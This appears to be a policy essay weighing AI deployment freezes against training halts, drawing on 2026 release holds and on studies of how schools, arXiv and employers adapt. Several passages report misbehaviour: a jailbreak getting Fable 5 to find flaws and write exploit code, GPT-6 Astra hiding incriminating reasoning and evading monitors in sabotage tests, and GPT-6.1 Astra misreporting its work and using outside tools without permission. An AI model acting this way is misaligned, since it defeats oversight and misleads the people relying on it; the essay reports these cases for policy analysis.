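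Losing half the output for two days adds up to one working day, a small loss over four weeks. The loss came mostly from the suddenness of the block, which a freeze on unreleased models wouldn't share. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data from more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Programmers are also better than most people at using Tor and similar tools, so their quick recovery is a poor guide to how teachers or shopkeepers coped.

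If a developer sold its new model abroad during a national freeze, people could get around the freeze in the same way, by appearing to connect from another country. A developer can prevent this by withholding the model everywhere, although people can still use a rival's model.

Italy gained better privacy controls from its four-week block of ChatGPT. The regulator already knew what changes it wanted from OpenAI and used the block to get them, so the block produced little new knowledge about how ChatGPT affected people.

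### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of learning without public use. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. By 2 June, the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

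Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until a maintainer confirms that it is real, writes a patch and persuades them to install it. Anthropic wrote that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and its June announcement did not include the number of flaws repaired.

An example shows why that figure matters. If the partners took about eight weeks to find the 10,000 flaws, each found 25 a week on average. A partner that found flaws at that rate, but whose engineers could repair only 10 a week, would have 120 waiting after eight weeks. Clearing them would take another 12 weeks, even if the partner stopped looking for more. Keeping the model from the public for those 12 weeks would help this partner, but giving it a stronger model for finding flaws would help only if the model also sped up repairs.

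Mythos Preview could help somewhat with repairs. Many partners were using it to write patches and to check new code before release, and they shared their working methods with each other. Anthropic was also talking with outside groups about how to review and patch far more flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

These are real changes in how institutions work, and the partners made them within weeks without any public use of the model. They count against the claim that societal adaptation has to wait for general release. But Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it chose organisations that presumably had skilled security teams and good reason to cooperate. The partners also had a well-defined job. Schools trying to work out what homework is for when every pupil has a capable AI model have a less defined problem, and they couldn't delegate it to 50 software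 companies.

#### Who was left out

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The new organisations included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the original group had mostly lacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

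Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 did, the enlarged Glasswing programme would reach one in a thousand of them. That fraction understates the benefit, because many partners supply software to others, and a single patch can protect millions of people outside the programme. Organisations that write their own software, or are slow to install other people's patches, gain least. Anthropic offered them Claude Security, a scanning product based on its weaker public models.

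A general release in April would have helped these organisations find flaws in their own software, but it would have given attackers the same model on the same day. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to fix many and wait for users to install the patches, so simultaneous access would probably have favoured attackers at first.

A single developer can give defenders a head start, but it can't control how long that lasts. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. By late June, less than three months after Glasswing began, a source had told Axios that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

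#### The route to general release

In the same June announcement, Anthropic said that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic had still not given the public everything that the Glasswing partners had, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these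 safeguards.

Anthropic therefore ended its hold on the model but kept access to the dangerous skill restricted. A freeze could likewise cover particular capabilities instead of whole models. The public would then benefit from ordinary use, and developers would learn from it. This arrangement depends on the filters, though, and the US government soon decided that it didn't trust them.

### The US directive against Fable 5

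At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all customers from both models because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

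#### Grounds

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify a recall. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension removed almost no danger, because an attacker could do the same with a model that was still on sale.

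Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the public has heard much more of its side than of the government's. The company and the government were also already in conflict. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes that the Pentagon had recently named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised broader concerns about frontier models with US officials. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decision was based on this one jailbreak.

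#### The end of the suspension

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that a single new filter, aimed at the technique in Amazon's report, resolved the 18-day standoff. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

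Anthropic says the new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A filter with a low error rate can still block many harmless requests. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block about 101, and about 100 of those would be harmless.

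Developers need a realistic mix of requests to measure how often a filter blocks them by mistake, and a freeze could make that mix harder to get. A developer can run a new filter on old conversations with earlier models, but people may ask a stronger model for different things. Anthropic reduced the effect of mistaken blocks by passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and telling the user, so the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

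The suspension also disrupted customers less than its scope suggests. Nobody could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, and customers could go back to older Claude models, although Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June. They could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

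#### What came out of it

Most of what Anthropic and the government learned in those 18 days was about how to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic had argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can make a model completely resistant. Neither side had an agreed measure of how serious a given jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

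- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher for ease and discoverability, because the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With a scale like this, the government could have asked for a new filter while the model stayed on sale, or ordered a recall if a jailbreak actually enabled Mythos-level hacking.

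Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests. None of this required a suspension, but Anthropic might have conceded less without one. Italy's regulator had secured changes from OpenAI in much the same way.

### OpenAI's delays and its cancelled model

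Washington applied the same reasoning to OpenAI before the Fable dispute was over. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6. OpenAI first offered the model as a limited preview. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI planned to reserve the riskiest hacking, biology and chemistry capabilities for vetted organisations, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the wider launch would come on 9 July.

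Two weeks of limits on who could buy GPT-5.6 gave Hugging Face no protection, because that month's attack came from OpenAI's own tests.

#### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next delay did affect work inside the company. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest level in its risk framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety testing and pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also stopped training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). None of the other holds described here included a pause in training.

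Anthropic did not follow, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had spent several weeks strengthening and testing its protections against hacking and against unauthorised actions by the model. It tested the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, attacked it with automated tools, and trained it to be stricter with users who seemed high-risk. OpenAI also checked its customer safeguards against the Hugging Face attack and concluded that those in place at the time would have prevented it.

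The company did all this without public use of Astra, although it drew on experience with older models. The delay did not solve every problem. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documents, points out that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, could keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and evade internal monitors in sabotage tests. A developer can evidently add filters and checks around a model in four weeks, but may not be able to make the model itself easier to oversee in that time.

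#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Zeff (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

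Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

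Internal testing found dishonesty and overreach, which would have been harmful in a model that acts on people's behalf, and OpenAI acted on the results before any customer was exposed. This is a clear improvement on the GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI launched even though some testers felt that something was off. OpenAI could also run the same tests on GPT-6 Astra for comparison. This helped because it is much easier to show that a new model is less honest than the last one than to decide how honest a model must be.

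The two releases also show that alignment does not improve steadily. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the next version was less well aligned than Astra. Customers could not have predicted this from their good experience with Astra.

OpenAI lost relatively little by cancelling, however. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models only the week before. Customers therefore had new products, and OpenAI expected its future models to be more capable still. The news came at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But the gap in its product line was short, as OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2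 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The episode shows that a company will skip a model it can soon replace, but not that one would hold back its best model for a year while competitors sold theirs.

### Withdrawing a model and holding one back

The Fable case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours and restore it just as easily. That makes such a model reversible in Gans's technical sense, but this was an easy test because Fable 5 was three days old and its users had close substitutes. After a year, companies would have rebuilt their work around it, and some people might have grown attached to it, as teenage users of Character.AI did to their chatbots.

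Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, as they can with a hosted model. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that it meant to let anyone download. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained the high standard by saying "This one can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported. OpenAI published the weights that August, after its staff had trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see what others might do with the model. Tests like these are worth a delay when the release can't be reversed, and a freeze that treated downloadable and hosted models alike would ignore the main difference between them.

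People got around these holds in different ways. Italians disguised their location, two graduates rebuilt GPT-2, and OpenAI reached Mythos-like capability on its own within three months. None of these cases involved a freeze that bound every developer in every country. Such a freeze would stop people from buying an equivalent model elsewhere and would delay anyone who needed a large company's resources to build one. It would do much less to control copies of stolen or published weights.

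The holds may also make laboratory learning look more effective than it is. A company usually delays a model because somebody has already found a fault in it, so these cases overrepresent faults that people can find without public use. If GPT-4o's flattery is typical of another kind of fault, models with such faults pass their tests and are released without ever appearing in a list of delayed releases, so the list can't be used to estimate how common those faults are.

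During most of the holds, people had a specific task. Glasswing's partners had to repair code, Anthropic had to block a jailbreak, and OpenAI had to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic's pause on general release in November 2026 similarly lasts until the company's misuse filters improve. In a freeze with only an end date, people would have no such task and might just wait for it to end.

These cases differ from proposed freezes most in length. OpenAI launched major models on about 9 July, 3 September and 17 November 2026, roughly one every nine weeks. At that pace, a one-year freeze would skip five or six releases, and unreleased capabilities would accumulate if training continued. Each of the 2026 holds delayed or skipped one release. The public was never more than a few months behind the laboratories, so these cases can't show how well people would cope with a year's progress arriving at once.

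## How institutions adapt to AI in use

During a year-long deployment freeze, schools, banks and journals would have more time to prepare for the next AI models but couldn't try them out. If institutions adapt mainly by dealing with each new model, a freeze would leave them unprepared for the models released after it. But if they already know more than they have had time to act on, they would lose little and might catch up.

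### From a new capability to its effects

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the stages by which an AI capability leads to harm. A developer creates the capability (development), people get access to it (diffusion), and somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). If that use succeeds, it does some immediate damage (initial harm), which may lead to larger losses (impact).

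A training halt restricts the development of AI, and a deployment freeze restricts its spread. Societal adaptation restricts neither and instead reduces the harm once AI is in use. It takes three forms: avoidance makes harmful use harder or more expensive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the losses when it does succeed. Climate policy has a similar split between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

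Bernardi and colleagues use the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a tailored message, perhaps posing as a coworker, to get into a company's computer systems. AI models can write such messages cheaply and in huge numbers. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the messages, or require a second employee to approve access to sensitive files. It could also keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief wouldn't know which stolen files were real.

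The table sorts these measures, with a few additions, by what a company must know before it can take them.

| Measure | Type | What the company must know | Does this require widespread use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide staff contact details | Avoidance | That AI can write tailored messages | No |
| Require a second approval | Defence | That AI can write tailored messages | No |
| Plant false documents | Remedy | Which files a thief would want | No |
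| Filter suspicious messages | Defence | What criminals' messages look like now | Mostly |
| Set aside money for losses | Remedy | How often attacks succeed and what they cost | Yes |
| Check that the defences work | Measurement | How many attacks get through | Partly, since the company can stage mock attacks |

Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 such messages a year and 1% of them work, causing 10 break-ins. If a rule requiring a second approval stops nine in ten, one break-in remains. Now suppose AI lets criminals send ten times as many messages and makes each one three times as likely to work. The company would suffer 300 break-ins a year without the rule and 30 with it. The rule stops the same share of attacks in both cases, so the company could sensibly adopt it before receiving any AI-written messages. But the company would have to experience real attacks to learn that it still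 faced 30 break-ins a year and needed to do more.

Defences that don't depend on recognising AI are the easiest to prepare in advance. Requiring a second approval works whoever wrote the message, so it still helps when criminals get a model that spells perfectly and filters that look for clumsy spelling stop catching their messages.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. People assess the risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. The measurements show which risks remain, and the cycle starts again.

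Some of the necessary information is available before a model exists, such as reports of large training runs, and more comes from testing before release. After release, people can learn where companies are installing the model, how customers use it and what goes wrong. For new models, a deployment freeze would preserve the sources available before release and remove most of those that come after. It would therefore damage the first step of the cycle less than the last, because nobody can measure how well a defence works against attacks that haven't happened.

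Institutions have sometimes acted on early information alone. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. The companies in Project Glasswing began fixing their software while Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

But people often fail to act on what they know. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to restrict smoking after the dangers were widely understood. The people who need to act may not have heard about a risk. They may also lack the money, skill or authority to deal with it, or need other countries to act too. Releasing another AI model solves none of these problems, though people sometimes agree to spend the money after they see the harm.

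Exposure therefore helps institutions adapt only if use reveals what AI does to people and institutions change in response to what it reveals. Schools provide the best evidence on the first condition, because researchers there have run randomised trials, assigning AI tutors to students by lot.

### What schools have learned from AI tutors

In the most encouraging trial, Google DeepMind and its partners tested the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini model with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). According to the LearnLM Team's *Teaching with Gemini*, the trial ran in 48 mathematics classrooms for eight weeks. The team asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons, for a total of 12 hours, and 69% of students reached that total.

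Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, notes that students took the final test without AI help, so the gain wasn't just from Gemini answering the questions, and that the main analysis covered 1,423 of the students who enrolled.

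Students also changed how they used Gemini. In the first week, 25% of their questions were requests for a solution, compared with 10% in the last week. This is some evidence that people learn to use AI well by using it, although teachers guided the lessons. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so a school that adopted the tutor in the same way might widen the gap between its stronger and weaker students.

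A larger and longer trial in Tennessee found a much smaller effect. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students at 18 middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use their existing remedial sessions to practise mathematics on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work.

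The students who got the program gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Of these students, 96% tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor, at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Khanmigo may have helped the students who messaged it, but too few did so often enough to show whether it worked.

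An AI tutor seems to have harmed students at a large US public university. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial there with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the drop was 0.29, with weaker evidence. Access also reduced students' activity on the university's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. This may partly be because students asked the tutor instead of opening the course pages, but their grades fell too. The losses were greater among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

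These trials differ in student age, subject, country and tutor, so they can't show which difference mattered. Teachers led the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone, while students in Tennessee had to choose to ask for help, which may explain part of the contrast. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) tested AI that instructors had designed for their own teaching and got a better result than Liu and colleagues did. Whether AI tutors work is therefore too broad a question for a university to ask.

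#### Use without a comparison

Millions of students were already using AI before these trials, but this experience had not settled whether AI tutors helped them learn. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education professor Brendan Bartanen explains that every instructor is trying out AI in some way, but their choices depend on who they are, what they teach and where they work. One instructor's experience is therefore a poor guide for another, and good evidence requires a deliberate comparison.

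None of these comparisons required a general release. The largest involved a few thousand students, and a developer could give a new model to that many people during a freeze if the rules allowed restricted release. General release might make such trials harder to run. In Tennessee, control classes in 14 of the 18 schools already used some mathematics software, though none of it had conversational AI, so Oreopoulos and Low couldn't measure the effect of the AI tutor alone. If every student had a capable AI tutor at home, researchers would struggle to find a comparison group.

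Trials are slow to report, however. The researchers in Sierra Leone finished collecting data on 10 December 2025 and dated their report 15 May 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. OpenAI has recently released a major model about every nine weeks, and at that pace two new models would come out during such a gap. Schools would be reading about an older model, and a pause in releases would help the evidence catch up.

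Findings about people depend less on which model was studied. Long before chatbots, researchers had found that students mostly ignore optional learning software, and that use rises when schools set aside time and teachers take part. Khanmigo had the same problem despite being far more capable than the older software. The next model may explain fractions better, but that won't help a student who doesn't ask for help.

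#### What Khan Academy changed

Khan Academy is a rare case of an institution that can be observed learning from AI use over several years. It had early access to GPT-4 and launched Khanmigo in 2023. Worried that a chatbot would do students' work for them, it designed the tutor to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Later research supported that choice. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while a version limited to tutoring avoided this harm. Khan Academy had therefore dealt with one serious danger without waiting for widespread use to confirm it.

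Students' lack of interest took longer to address. Three years after the launch, Khan Academy's leaders admitted that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students. On 29 January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent it messages. Khan Academy then began a broader redesign in which Khanmigo takes part throughout practice, but this came too late for the Tennessee trial to test.

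Khan Academy learned something from public use and acted on it, but this took about three years, even though it could see every message and rewrite its own software. An ordinary school district would probably take longer, because it also has to train teachers, negotiate contracts and persuade parents.

### Effects on jobs

AI's effects on employment are harder to study in a laboratory. A developer can test whether a model can do a junior accountant's tasks, but not whether firms will then hire fewer junior accountants, give them different work or take on more clients. That depends on the decisions of thousands of employers, so researchers can't find out until the technology is widely used.

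Even then they can misread the evidence. A common method is to compare employment in jobs that AI could do with employment in other jobs. If each group starts with 100 young people and five move from the exposed jobs to the others, the exposed group ends up about 10% smaller, with 95 people against 105. This could be mistaken for job losses, although everyone still has a job. The people who moved may still be worse off if their new jobs pay less. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual workers for years and separate the effect of AI from interest rates, trade and everything else that affects hiring.

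Governments can prepare for job losses from AI without a precise estimate of how many there will be, because unemployment benefits and retraining help people who lose their jobs for any reason. A precise estimate would help more with decisions about scale, such as how much money to set aside.

Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption of the labour market could cause mass dissatisfaction and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. The effect on jobs can only be measured through widespread use, but by the time the evidence is convincing, the easiest time to respond may have passed.

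### How arXiv responded to a flood of papers

AI's effect on arXiv, the largest website where researchers share papers before peer review, was visible without a trial. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two to double again. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 requests for support from staff and moderators.

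Volunteers check the papers submitted to arXiv. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up too much of the volunteers' time. Other authors then waited days or weeks for their papers to appear. Moderators were seeing a growing number of dense, AI-written papers and more cases of researchers splitting one study into several articles.

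arXiv changed its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI-generated slop. On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once.

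arXiv's response is much better evidence that AI use can make institutions change than the tutor trials are. People had known for years that AI models could write passable papers, but arXiv acted when the papers arrived. Its early rules also addressed the particular kinds of paper causing trouble, and those kinds would have been hard to predict.

#### Whether the cap worked

Submissions rose again in October, by 4.4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Doubling every two years requires growth of about 3% a month, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

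One month is too short to judge, and the cap may have had an effect that doesn't show in the total. If 500 people had each been submitting ten papers a month, limiting them to two would have removed 4,000 papers, about a tenth of September's total. A drop that large should have been visible. Since none appeared, there may have been fewer such people, or an increase in other submissions may have offset the drop. Frequent submitters may also have found a way around the rule. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups could take turns submitting.

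The total is also the wrong measure if the aim was to share moderators' time more fairly. arXiv would do better to track how long authors wait, how many papers moderators reject and how much of moderators' time the most frequent submitters take up. It could use these figures to decide whether to keep the cap, tighten it or try something else, which is the last step in the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

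Avasthi (2026) thinks arXiv's cap is the wrong way to adapt. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and she objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours arXiv's volunteers can spare. She would rather change the system than restrict the flow of papers. (She disclosed that Claude had organised her post from her own complaints and ideas.) Her objection is strong if many of the extra papers are good, but arXiv says many don't meet its standards.

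arXiv itself calls the cap a stopgap, to give it time to improve its tools and work out what it should expect of authors who use AI. A deployment freeze would give it more of that time. Submissions could keep rising during a freeze as more researchers took up existing models, but at least those models would stay the same while arXiv learned to deal with them. On the other hand, arXiv might want a newer model to help its moderators, and a freeze could keep that from it too.

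### Release as practice

OpenAI argues for a gradual transition partly because it gives institutions practice in adapting. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, meaning how well it can carry out the cycle of assessing, responding and measuring. If institutions build this capacity by using it, each new model helps prepare them for the next, and a freeze would interrupt that preparation.

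arXiv lends this some support. After four rounds of new rules, its staff presumably know more about what authors will do in response to a rule than they did a year earlier, and that knowledge should be useful whatever the next model can do. Hospitals or courts that have never had to deal with AI at all would start from further behind.

But practice helps only if an institution can see the results of one response before it needs the next. Schools often make large changes only once a year, and several new models may arrive in that time. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier systems in stages to give society more time to adapt, and the same reasoning supports leaving enough time between stages.

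Others think institutions determine how fast AI changes society, whatever developers do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that a technology transforms society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Electric motors, for example, made factories much more productive only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

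Supporters of release can argue that new models are less dangerous than they look, because most institutions will take years to put them to important uses. Supporters of a freeze can answer that institutions would then lose little by waiting, since they have barely begun to absorb the models they have. Khan Academy's experience fits both views. In 2026 it was still working out how to get students to use a kind of tutor it had launched in 2023.

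The argument from slow change is weakest for crime. A bank may need a year to buy and test a new security system, while a criminal can switch to a better model in an afternoon. When harmful users adapt faster than the institutions they attack, a new release puts those institutions further behind before they can catch up through practice.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for any plan to learn from use, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Joshua Gans's model of irreversible adoption expresses part of this dilemma mathematically.

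The university trial illustrates why it matters to find harm early. Liu and colleagues found lower grades while only 30 instructors were involved, and a university could withdraw a tutor on that scale before the next term. Suppose instead that every course had used the tutor for five years, and the university had cut its human teaching assistants to pay for it. The evidence of harm might be just as strong, but the university would have to find the money to hire and train new assistants, and students who had never studied without AI might resist the change.

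A randomised trial is one way out of Collingridge's dilemma, because it can reveal a harm while few people depend on the technology. Another, which Collingridge favoured, is to keep decisions easy to reverse. A school might keep its old textbooks and teaching staff for a few years after adopting an AI tutor. The school will have wasted that money if the tutor works well, so schools are unlikely to do this unless somebody requires it or pays for it.

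The dilemma is a good argument against the claim that society can release AI and correct mistakes as they appear. It is a less complete argument for a freeze, which keeps people from becoming dependent on a new model but doesn't by itself reveal the model's effects. Even a well-run trial during a freeze would come too early to detect harms that appear only after years of use.

### Adapting during a freeze

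During a deployment freeze, institutions could still adapt to the models already in use. arXiv could go on revising its rules, schools could run trials, and banks could add checks against AI-written fraud. But they would lose the chance to practice with new capabilities.

The value of adapting to current AI models depends partly on which lessons still apply to later ones. A company that requires a second employee to approve requests for sensitive files has some protection against a future model that imitates voices better, provided that employee checks the request independently. Students will probably still be reluctant to ask for help after several generations of AI tutors. arXiv's defences are less likely to last, because its moderators mostly look for poor work. If a new model could write thousands of sound but trivial papers, moderators would need a different reason to reject them, and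 they would benefit from discussing one before such a model is released.

Developers could support this kind of preparation during a freeze by publishing what their unreleased models can do and by letting selected institutions try them. A bank could use a new model to stage mock phishing attacks on its own staff, and a few universities could test one as a tutor. Bernardi and colleagues suggest experiments on plausibly representative groups of users, which would avoid the bias of a programme limited to experts.

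Small groups can't reproduce effects that come from everybody using a model at once. If a developer gave its new model to 200 researchers and each of them submitted two extra papers a month, arXiv would receive 400 more papers a month, about 1% of its current total, and its moderators would hardly notice. A small group also can't reproduce effects on the job market, where firms respond to what their competitors do. A freeze would delay what institutions learn about these effects until after the model's release.

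A freeze also buys only limited time. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, according to Bernardi and colleagues, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, including some who won't observe a freeze. The second approval, the endowed retraining fund and the better moderation system would then have to work against models released without anyone's agreement.

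## Halting training while release continues

A training halt would give schools, banks and journals time with AI models that stay the same. Researchers could finish a trial before the model they studied went out of date. Effects that appear only when millions of people use a model, such as effects on jobs, would continue to emerge. But institutions would lose practice with stronger systems.

A long training halt would eventually stop new releases too. At OpenAI's recent pace of a major model every nine weeks, a company with two finished models in reserve would run out of new ones in about four months. After that, the public would get no new models, as in a deployment freeze, but it would already have the latest ones the companies had built.

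### What the proposals would do with existing models

The campaign group PauseAI wants governments to stop the development of the largest general models until there is broad agreement that people know how to build them safely. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* would apply the pause to any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (weights), uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. It does not address what should happen to models that people already use.

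GPT-4 dates from 2023, and every frontier model now on sale is more capable. If the third threshold applied today, it could stop developers from retraining the models they already sell as well as from building better ones. This would hinder repairs, because developers often fix faults by further training, as OpenAI did when it taught its long-running model to remember instructions over long tasks. PauseAI would allow certain training runs to be approved, and repairs would be obvious candidates. If they were not approved, customers would keep finding faults that developers could only work around with filters and new instructions.

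Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, while preserving access to current, safe applications. Governments could easily disagree about which existing models are safe, given the dispute over whether one jailbreak justified recalling Claude Fable 5.

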